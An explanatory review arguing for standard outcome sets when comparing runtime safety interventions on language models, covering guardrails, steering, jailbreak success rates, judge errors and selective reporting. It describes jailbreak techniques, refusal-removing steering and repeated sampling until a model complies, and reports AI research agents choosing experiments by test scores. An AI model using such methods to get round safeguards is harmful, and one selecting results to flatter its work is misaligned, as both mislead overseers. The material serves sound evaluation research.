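# Core outcome sets for comparing inference-time safety interventions on language models

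## What is being compared, and what a core outcome set is

Inference-time safety interventions are measures that make a language model safer while it is running, without retraining it. A system prompt that lists what the model should refuse is one such measure, and a filter that screens the model's answers is another. Researchers test these measures in different ways, so a reader can rarely set one paper's result beside another's. Clinical researchers met the same difficulty in trials of medical treatments. One of their remedies was the core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every study in an area should measure and report. (An outcome is anything a study measures to judge an intervention's effects, good or bad.)

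Two invented papers show the difficulty. In the first, a research group sends a model 200 plainly worded harmful requests and counts a response as safe if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The group's filter cuts the model's compliance from 40% of the requests to 8%. In a further test on harmless questions that sound dangerous, the filter blocks 12%. In the second paper, another group sends a different model 500 harmful requests disguised as fiction or computer code, and a separate language model grades whether each answer gives real help. Compliance falls from 60% to 20%. This group reports no test on harmless questions, but it reports that the model's score on a general-knowledge exam drops by one point.

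Nobody can tell from these papers which filter is better. The first removes a larger share of the harmful compliance (four fifths against two thirds), but the second removes more in percentage points (40 against 32). The first group never tried disguised requests, and its filter might let most of them through. Its 8% harmful compliance rate may also be too low, since a model can apologise and then answer anyway, and a phrase-matching rule would count that as safe. The second filter might block half of all harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the exam would hardly show it because few exam questions sound dangerous. Reanalysing the published numbers can't settle the comparison, so someone would have to run both filters on the same model, with the same requests and the same grader, and look for the same side effects.

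### Four families of intervention

What a safety measure can damage depends a good deal on how it works. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers seven classes of runtime control: prompts, guardrails, decoding changes, activation steering, runtime unlearning, pruning, and systems in which several models check each other.

A prompt-based intervention changes only the model's input text. The developer may add safety rules to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), include worked examples of refusals, or paraphrase the user's request before passing it on. This needs no access to the model's internals. But small changes of wording can undo the effect, and a general safety warning tends to make the model more likely to refuse any request, even when it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Longer prompts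 also add computation to every request.

A guardrail is a separate check on a model's input or output that doesn't change the model itself. It may be a list of forbidden patterns, a small classifier, or a second language model such as Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts text into categories of unsafe content. When the check flags text, the system blocks it, redacts it or generates a new answer. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system acts. A stricter threshold stops more harmful text but also more harmless text, so the harm rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold. If a paper reports the harm rate at one threshold and the false-alarm rate at another, no single setting of the guardrail produces both results. Researchers should therefore take all the measurements at one fixed setting, usually called the operating point.

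Decoding interventions act while a language model generates text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the intervention alters these probabilities just before the software draws the next token from them. SafeDecoding, for instance, compares the probabilities from a safety-trained version of the model with those from the original and uses the difference to favour safer tokens. The typical side effect is incoherent text, which occurs when a method suppresses tokens too strongly. Computing a second set of probabilities, as SafeDecoding does, also takes time.

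Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on its way to the next token. The researcher collects a set of prompts that bring out some behaviour, such as refusal, and a contrasting set that does not, and runs both through the model. She averages the activations at a chosen layer over each set, then subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction associated with refusal. In later conversations, the software adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at the same layer. The size of the multiple sets the strength of the steering, and a negative multiple reverses it, so the same method can remove refusals as well as add them. Strong steering can move the activations outside the range that the model normally produces, and fluency, accuracy or reasoning may then suffer.

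Counting false alarms would catch the usual failing of a guardrail but miss the garbled prose that a decoding method can produce when applied too strongly. If each group measures only the side effect it expects from its own kind of intervention, papers on different kinds will have few outcomes in common. Developers also combine interventions, and according to *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a guardrail and a decoding method can together suppress many harmless answers even if each looks acceptable alone.

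### Harm, usefulness and the judge

The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that the model complied. An attack may be a plain harmful request or a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safety training. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, compares all three. People are best at catching sarcasm and context, but they are slow and expensive, and their standards differ with culture and values. Rules that look for words such as "Sorry" are fast, but they mislabel harmful answers that contain those words. Model judges can take account of context at scale, though their verdicts are sensitive to the wording of their instructions.

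Some models are used as both judges and guardrails. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are among the evaluators that Liu and colleagues describe and among the guardrails in the 2026 survey of runtime control. A study that used one of them in both roles would be evaluating a guardrail with its own judgments.

Liu and colleagues found that researchers have no agreed way to measure attack success, the most widely used safety metric. They see "no clear and specific measurement method" for it and call the reproducibility of results poor. Test material also varies widely. Their overview lists more than thirty general safety datasets, which range from 160 to 425,000 items and divide harm into 3 to 66 categories. They based their judgement on wide reading rather than a count of papers, so it shows that practice differs but not how often. The problem remained a year later, when MLCommons (2026),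 a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, described jailbreak testing as ad hoc, with evaluators often relying on informal collections of attacks and grouping them by result instead of by how they work.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) concerns overconfident answers from clinical language models that have incomplete information. As the title indicates, the safety gains depended on the judge, and the loss of helpfulness depended on the model. The researchers treated their model judge as if it were a diagnostic test and compared it with an independent judge and with blinded clinicians. They knew of no single reporting guideline for such a benchmark, so they adapted several from medical AI.

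Over-refusal and utility capture what an intervention may make worse. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. Utility is how well the model does ordinary work, such as answering questions correctly or following instructions. A model can score as well as ever on a mathematics exam and still refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, so a good utility score does not rule out over-refusal. Robustness is whether the protection holds when conditions change, for example when attackers adapt or the conversation moves into another language. Another outcome is the delay, computing or extra tokens the intervention adds.

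### What to measure and how to measure it

A core outcome set is a standardised set of outcomes that all trials in an area of health should measure and report "as a minimum". This definition comes from the COMET Initiative, which began in Liverpool in 2010 and keeps a public database of core outcome sets. Patients, clinicians and researchers typically agree on the outcomes through rounds of voting and discussion. The COMET Initiative's *About COMET* states that researchers may also measure other outcomes.

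A list of outcome names is not enough to make trials comparable. *The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017) separates what to measure, such as anxiety, from how to measure it, such as with the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale. It cites a survey of 10,000 trials involving people with schizophrenia that found 2,194 different scales in use. Investigators could agree on which symptoms matter and still publish results that can't be combined. Developers of a core set therefore usually agree on the outcomes first and choose definitions and instruments afterwards.

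*Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, from October 2026, divides the definition of an outcome more finely, into six elements. The researchers randomly sampled 225 trials, with 3,424 outcomes, and revised their scheme until they could define outcomes without changing it further. The table applies the six elements to an anxiety trial and, by analogy, to a study of a language model; the values are illustrative.

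| Element | Anxiety trial | Language-model study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome domain | Anxiety | Compliance with harmful requests |
| Specific measurement | Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | A named set of prompts and a named judge with fixed instructions |
| Specific metric | Percentage change since the start of treatment | Highest harm score among the attempts at each request |
| Cutoff | A fall of more than 50% | A score of 4 or more out of 5 |
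| Variable type | Yes or no for each patient | Yes or no for each request |
| Time point | Week 8 | After ten attempts |

The attack success rate is then the share of requests with a "yes". Both invented papers measured compliance with harmful requests, so both would satisfy a core set that specified only that outcome, even though their prompts and judges differ. A core outcome set for safety interventions would have to fix the lower rows too, or results would be no easier to compare than they are today. For a language model, the measurement instrument is the prompts, judge, scoring rules and threshold together, because changing any of them can change the result.

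### Changes made after the results are in

Selective reporting means publishing some measured outcomes and leaving out others because of how they turned out. The second invented group would have done this if it had tested its filter on harmless questions, seen it block 30% of them, and left the figure out. Outcome switching means reporting outcomes that differ from those specified in advance without saying so. An example would be if the group had planned to use human judges, found a disappointing gain, and reported the model judge's verdicts instead without mentioning the change.

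A reader can detect a switch only by comparing the paper with an earlier plan. In a clinical trial, the most important part of that plan is the primary outcome. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, describes it as the prespecified outcome of greatest importance to patients, clinicians and others with a stake in the answer. The trial's main claim is based on this outcome, and researchers use it to work out how many participants they need. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for trial protocols, recommends naming only one, partly because having several leaves room for selective reporting. Preregistration puts a dated plan on public record before anyone knows the results.

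The plan has to be detailed to be useful. Kahan and Jairath (2018), in *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, reanalysed a trial of two blood-transfusion strategies for patients with bleeding in the upper gut, using eight definitions of the main clinical outcome, further bleeding. The definitions differed on whether to count bleeding that had never stopped, whether a clinician could judge from symptoms or someone had to see the bleeding directly, and whether counting ended at discharge or at day 28. The odds ratio, where 1 means no difference between the strategies, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and five of the eight results were statistically significant. The trial's investigators had specified one definition, but a plan that specified only "further bleeding" would have allowed all eight. This is a single trial, and other outcomes may be less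 sensitive to how they are defined. Still, a plan for a filter study that specified only "attack success" would leave researchers a similar choice of prompts, judges and thresholds.

Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* that a mismatch between a study's plan and its published paper does not prove bias, because researchers sometimes have good scientific reasons for a change and disclose it. They add that registration makes later changes easier to identify but cannot remove bias in the original design.

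Registration also doesn't make two groups choose the same outcomes. Both could register careful plans, follow them exactly, and publish papers as hard to compare as the invented ones. A core outcome set addresses differing and missing outcomes. Williamson and colleagues expect it to reduce selective reporting as well. It should help with omissions, because if every paper is supposed to report over-refusal, a paper without it has a visible gap. But when a paper does report an over-refusal figure, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers tried three judges and five thresholds before settling on it without a dated plan to check it against.

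### The nearest existing sets

No core outcome set for inference-time safety interventions, finished or in progress, had been found by December 2026. The closest projects in COMET's database are both unfinished and both about healthcare. One, the CARE study, concerns conversational agents that use AI. The COMET Initiative's entry *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes the other, which Rachel Kuo at Oxford leads and which runs from June 2026 to July 2028. Her team objects that studies of image-reading tools default to measuring diagnostic accuracy, although equally accurate tools can have different effects on clinicians' behaviour and therefore on patients' safety. Neither project covers safety filters, decoding changes or steering. Evidence on whether a core set would work for these is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from the record of core outcome sets in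 medicine and from language-model studies designed to answer other questions.

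## Audits of which results papers and developers report

A core outcome set is partly a remedy for selective reporting, so the case for one depends on how often machine-learning researchers report selectively. There is little direct evidence. A few researchers have audited papers, a public leaderboard and companies' safety reports. They found many gaps but could seldom tell whether anyone had left a result out because it was bad.

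Testing an intervention on more metrics raises the chance of a false success. Suppose an intervention has no real effect, and its developers test it on k independent metrics at the usual 5% significance level. Each metric has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant effect, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five metrics and 40% for ten. If the developers publish only the success, readers see one test with an apparent error rate of 5%.

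Real metrics are seldom independent. Two judges who score the same responses will often agree, and if they always agreed, the second would add no chance of a false success. When metrics tend to rise and fall together, the chance of a false success is between 5% and the figure the formula gives. Testing many metrics does no harm if the paper reports them all. A researcher with ten metrics can also require each to pass at the 0.5% level, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. But a reader who sees one metric can't make that correction without knowing about the other nine.

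### Where the unpublished attempts are visible

Outsiders can rarely see withheld results, but Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, gave them a partial view. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the organisers let some companies enter several unnamed variants of a model, look at the scores, and publish only the one they preferred. In a further set of contests collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories.

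The best of several scores is too high on average even when the variants are equally good, because every score includes random error and the company keeps the highest. Singh and colleagues checked this by entering two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, yet four other models ranked between the copies. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

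It is less clear how much a company gains from entering many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this and report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures can't come from the same simulation, because the expected best score can only rise as the number of variants grows. The study established that some companies had many chances to select and that selection inflates scores. It could not establish how much any company benefited, because the researchers couldn't see the private variants' scores. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

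The leaderboard measures which answers people prefer and hardly measures safety. But a safety filter's developer could select results in the same way, by trying ten thresholds on the test prompts and publishing only the best result. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard's organisers permanently publish every score, including those of private variants.

An experimenter can also detect unpublished attempts by controlling all the available choices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. They offered the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving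 more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. Then they mislabelled some of the test data to lower one measure more than the other. For a simple baseline model, the gap between the measures was three to five percentage points. A system that selected results for being favourable would report only the higher measure.

Luo and colleagues varied which measure they had lowered and which one the instructions listed first, and ran each system ten times for each combination. They found no evidence that the systems chose the flattering measure. The order of the list mattered much more. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only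 the shape measure, which was the flattering choice there, but three runs are too few to show a preference. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 it reported neither and used alternatives such as the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy.

The systems did select on results when they chose which experiment to pursue, using a scoring step that picks the most promising of several candidates. Luo and colleagues gave this step sets of five experiments, then reversed the test scores within each set so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 0% of trials before and 49% after. Agent Laboratory shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5%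 for the best experiment and from 1% to 10% for the worst. Choosing among experiments by their test scores inflates the published result, as keeping the best leaderboard variant does, so researchers should keep test data for a final check.

A core outcome set would not prevent this, because a paper could report every listed outcome for the experiment that happened to turn out best. The finding about metrics covers only two systems, running on models from 2025 or earlier. It is weak evidence about human researchers, whose careers and reputations may depend on a good result.

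### Where only the finished papers are visible

Most auditors have only the published papers. Without a plan that predates the results, they cannot tell whether researchers measured a missing outcome and left it out or never measured it. Auditors of clinical trials can often consult a registered plan, which is how they estimate rates of outcome switching.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether faults can be detected from a finished paper alone. They asked a language model to look for four faults, including selective choice of metrics, in projects by the two AI systems. Half of the projects contained the fault being tested for, and the researchers had planted some of the faults. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, about as accurate as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without the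 fault. Expert human reviewers might do better, but they would also lack the information missing from the paper.

Auditors can still count the results that papers omit. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) examined 40 papers from 2022 to 2025 on methods that use what was learned from earlier tasks to choose which experiment to run next. Some metrics for these methods measure the final result, such as whether the search found the best option, and others measure how quickly it found good options. Only 20% of the papers reported both kinds of metric. The other 80% reported one kind, and 30% of all the papers reported just one metric.

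Researchers can change which method wins by reporting only one metric. On a benchmark of drug responses with a limit of 100 trials, REIGN found the best option 71.5% of the time, against 65.2% for a greedy method, which always tries whatever looks best so far. But the greedy method found good options faster. The trial limit also mattered. With 50 trials, the greedy method was best at finding the top option too. Of the 40 papers, 39 tested their methods at only one trial limit per benchmark.

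These numbers show that papers left out results, but not that researchers concealed them. Researchers may report one kind of metric because earlier papers in their field did, or because it suits the application they have in mind. The audit is also small, and one person coded it, although the published data include the quotation behind each decision. Thomas was arguing for a new way of comparing these methods, and so had a reason to look hard for faults in the existing comparisons.

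Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger audit, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*. They randomly sampled 101 of an estimated 1,585 papers that appeared between 2019 and 2023 and used machine learning to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. The sampled papers each reported one to nine performance metrics, and only about 45% used formal statistical inference. The researchers checked each paper for nine kinds of problem in design or reporting and found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper and only one paper that had none.

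Because of the random sampling, these figures represent their field better than Thomas's represent his, but they mostly concern weak methods and incomplete description. They also limit where the arithmetic at the start of this section applies, because a study with no significance test has no 5% error rate to inflate. Researchers who run no test can still publish the best of several metrics, and readers then have no estimate of how easily chance could have produced that result.

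Companies' reports on their new models can be audited in a similar way. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, for example to make a weapon. Its creators consulted experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items, or 23 if alternatives, such as human and automated grading, are counted as one item. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

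Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. None met the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have overturned the conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. Even for versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two companies reported human scores but no intervals.

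OpenAI's use of that test shows that the answer format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. Its report used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder format in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring an agreed method.

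Reed and colleagues helped to write STREAM and chose three reports that were unusually detailed for their time. All three predate the standard, and companies may report differently now. The audit assesses how well a company describes the tests it publishes, so it cannot reveal tests that a company ran and left out. STREAM addresses that gap in one respect, because its item on the conditions that would overturn a result also covers whether the company registered those conditions in advance.

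### Do the gaps follow the results?

In one test, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, found no evidence that missing results are more common where results are worse, as would be expected if researchers left out unfavourable ones. They collected 2,507 comparisons between methods of scientific analysis, from 268 papers in 27 disciplines. Numerical performance results were available for 87% of the comparisons, but numerical computing costs for only 45%.

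In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced an older method. Manso and colleagues tested whether papers were more likely to give cost figures when the network performed better than the method it replaced, and found no significant difference (p = 0.814). If there were no link, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about four times in five. With this many comparisons, the test would probably have detected a difference of ten percentage points, although comparisons from the same paper are not fully independent. This is the most direct statistical test of selective omission among these studies. Its result counts against the idea that missing numbers usually hide poor performance, and much of the omission may instead be habit.

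The test doesn't rule out that researchers hid a method's cost when it was high, whatever the method's performance, which is when someone who wanted to flatter the method would have most reason to hide it. Manso and colleagues did not test for this directly, but their figures allow a rough check. The network was both worse and more expensive in 19.3% of the 1,122 comparisons, but in only 10.8% of the 435 that had numerical costs. Their percentages also imply that numerical costs were available for about half of the comparisons where the network was no more expensive than the older method, and for a third of those where it was more expensive.

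Part of that difference has an innocent explanation. Neural networks that replace slow physical simulations usually need much less computation than the simulations, and papers on them report computational requirements in numbers more often (46%, against 36% when the network replaces a statistical method), perhaps because speed is the reason for using them. This accounts for roughly a third of the difference, and other reporting habits in particular fields may account for more. All these figures exclude papers that didn't mention computational requirements, because Manso and colleagues included a paper only if it described them in words or numbers.

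### Steering and guardrail papers

Nobody appears to have published an audit of which outcomes papers on steering or guardrails report. The closest is *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), on defences for models that handle images as well as text, but it re-examines only its authors' own earlier results. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail study, checked the released code of four other test programs for one flaw that could make a defence look better than it is, and found no published number that the flaw had inflated. Code can therefore settle some questions that a paper leaves open, though it covers only the experiments that researchers choose to release.

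*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a retest of defences that alter or screen a user's prompt. Every defence designed for single messages made the model less safe under at least one condition, and the largest effect in the study was an increase in successful attacks. The paper recommends that researchers report such increases as main results. But a retest cannot show whether the original developers had seen these unfavourable results.

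*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering and related methods, notes the lack of standardised evaluation methods. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this. Four concern changes inside the model. In *TERM* (2026), Dang, Zhang and colleagues weaken or reverse part of a model's internal processing when its attention drifts from the pattern it had while reading the prompt. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) and *CircuitSteer* (2026) present steering methods, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examines whether steering for other purposes, such as shorter answers, weakens safety. The other two papers concern guardrails. *GuardReasoner* (2025) introduces one, and *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) compares several, including commercial products. Because the six papers are only illustrations, they do not show how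 common any practice is. The lists in the table are not exhaustive, so an outcome missing from them may still have been measured.

| Paper | Intervention | Outcomes include |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Adjusting a layer's updates during generation | Share of jailbreaks resisted, over seven attacks; over-refusal; general instruction-following; generation speed |
| *Constitutional adapters* | Steering | Attack success; over-refusal; general knowledge; mathematics; coding; use of software tools |
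| *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* | Steering for purposes other than safety | Change in attack success, over seven attacks; over-refusal; strength of the intended effect |
| *CircuitSteer* | Steering | Toxicity and fluency, each rated from 0 to 2 by a judge |
| *GuardReasoner* | Guardrail | F1 score on three classification tasks; computing time; memory |
| *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* | Several guardrails | F1 score on ordinary prompts and on harmless prompts that look dangerous; delay |

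Most of these papers address both protection and side effects, but their numbers would be hard to combine. A toxicity rating from 0 to 2 cannot be converted into an attack success rate. The F1 score merges missed cases and false alarms into one number, so a reader can't recover either. Papers that share an outcome also measure it differently. Dang and colleagues average over-refusal across two sets of harmless prompts, XSTest and OKTest. *Constitutional adapters* pairs XSTest with OR-Bench-Hard instead, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. Wider coverage is feasible, since *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) offers 15 metrics, 11 of them for side effects.

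Some of these papers also report unfavorable results. *Constitutional adapters* reports that one type of intervention raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, and that some versions made the model worse at coding and tool use. Dang and colleagues report that their method raised over-refusal in one model, Qwen3-14B, from 2.9% to 7.4%. Their combined score, which subtracts the over-refusal rate from the share of jailbreaks resisted, still improved for that model, so a reader who saw only that score would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

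Dang and colleagues also say they have left to future work any tests against attackers who adapt to the defence and attacks spread over several messages. Readers of that statement can see that these outcomes are missing because nobody has measured them yet. Those who design a core outcome set could ask for a similar statement wherever a paper lacks a listed outcome. A dishonest author could still lie, but readers would no longer have to guess why an honest author had left an outcome out.

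## Experiments that score the same responses in different ways

Attack success and over-refusal figures from two papers may not be comparable, because they depend partly on how the researchers prompted the model and scored its answers. Several groups have measured the effect of scoring by collecting a model's responses once and scoring them in several ways, so any difference between the results comes from the scoring. Most of these experiments compare models or attacks, but researchers who test a filter or a steering method use the same kinds of prompts and judges.

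### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that readers can meaningfully compare two attack success rates if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two studies' estimands, the exact quantities they are trying to estimate, are comparable. The second is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate accurately measures its own estimand.

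Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a hypothetical medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on standard care, but the investigators counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for standard care. Under any treatment, more patients are alive after two years than after three, so a larger trial or a significance test would not make the comparison valid. No reasonable medical researcher would make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues often find it in research on jailbreaks.

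One published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and had a judge assess only that response. For the second, they generated one response to each request. The 89% therefore estimates how often the model complies at least once in 392 attempts, while the 31% estimates how often it complies in a single attempt.

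A short derivation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a single response to a given request counts as a success. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a request has probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of K = 392 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A one-attempt test would make the same request look almost harmless.

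The number of attempts also changes how effective an intervention looks. If a filter halves p from 0.01 to 0.005, harmful compliance in a one-attempt test falls by half, from 1% to 0.5%. Over 392 attempts, it falls by only about an eighth, from 98% to 86%.

Readers cannot convert between one-attempt and many-attempt success rates from a published average, because requests differ in how easily they succeed. If two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% for any number of attempts. If each of the ten instead succeeds one time in five, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but practically every request succeeds at least once in 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at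 the highest temperatures. The rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Repeating a request unchanged can rival a sophisticated attack. When a Llama 2 model received each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, although that study used a different judge.

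The choice of requests is also part of the estimand. The earlier study had presented the 160 requests as violations of AI companies' policies, but some were questions a model can answer without breaking its developer's rules, such as how the subscription model of adult websites works. If an intervention blocks such questions, a study that uses this list would record these over-refusals as a safety gain.

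### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Even with matching estimands, the reported rate depends on the judge's errors. Let a be the true rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it counts as harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. Harmful responses make up a fraction a of the total and add TPR × a to the reported rate. Harmless ones make up the remaining 1 − a and add FPR × (1 − a). So

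expected reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems with the same true rate of harmful responses, 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Their figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the expected measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For the second system, the judge flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The second system appears 14 percentage points more dangerous, although the two are equally safe. Using the same judge for both systems did not prevent this error, and the judge's overall accuracy did not reveal it.

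The two systems could also be one model with and without a safety intervention. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the formula implies that the reported reduction equals the true reduction multiplied by TPR − FPR. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and a filter lowers true harmful compliance from 40% to 8%. The reported rate falls from 42% to 16.4%, so a filter that removed four fifths of harmful compliance appears to have removed about three fifths. A researcher who knows the error rates can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula: a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

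The correction fails if the intervention changes the judge's error rates and the researcher keeps using the old ones. This can happen because interventions change how a model writes. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluation, cites an earlier finding that judges made more false positives on models with a defence called circuit breakers than on ordinary models. Those judges would have understated the defence's benefit. Steering that garbles a model's prose might also lead a judge to overstate or understate its benefit.

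Beyer and colleagues also give an example in which a judge's unequal errors affected a comparison between two models. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 87.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet safe on about 78.9%, a statistically significant gap (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the gap was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated the safe rate by 11 points for Claude and 4.5 for o1. The automated figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

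Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) consider a judge that independently misflags each harmless response with 1% probability. If a researcher collects 50 harmless responses to every request and counts a request as broken when the judge flags any of them, the reported attack success rate is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, although the true rate is zero. A researcher who had tested this judge only on single harmless responses would have found it 99% accurate and might reasonably have trusted it.

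### Identical responses, different verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses in three ways. The first was keyword matching, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. The second was a trained classifier. The third was a language model, Qwen3, which checked whether each response was a refusal and then rated how specific and convincing it was.

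The scoring methods disagreed most about an attack that translates the request into a language for which the models have little training data. Of the 150 pairs of model and request across the three models, keyword matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and Qwen3 only 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. The researchers read the 50 responses that the classifier's selection step had picked for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrase but gave no help either.

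No single conversion factor can reconcile the classifier's scores with Qwen3's, because neither judge was consistently stricter. The classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 on the translation attack, but it counted none for an attack that wraps the request in fiction, where Qwen3 counted 56 of 150 (37.3%).

The researchers also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one attempt each, the success rate was zero under all three scoring methods. With 100 attempts each, at a common default temperature, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One researcher read the responses and estimated the rate at roughly 42%. The 100% figure is mostly an artefact of the scoring, since some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. But the manual estimate suggests that the model eventually gives harmful answers to many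 requests that it refuses at first.

The size of these gaps is specific to the experiment. It covered three small models and 50 requests, the researchers did not repeat the full run, and nobody had validated Qwen3 as a judge in this setting. Some of the attacks also used Qwen3 to write or select prompts. When an attack produced several responses to a request, the three methods chose among them differently. Keyword matching counted a success in any response, while the classifier scored only one response, which a separate model picked. Part of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% may therefore come from the choice of response, although the 31 useless translations show that much of it comes from the judging.

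In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 2,080 responses from two Llama models under two attacks. For one of the attacks, the first author labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, following a written guideline, and found 48 successes (4.6%). The judges' rates on the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 of these responses, nearly all of them failures. The 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 that the first author had labelled as successes.

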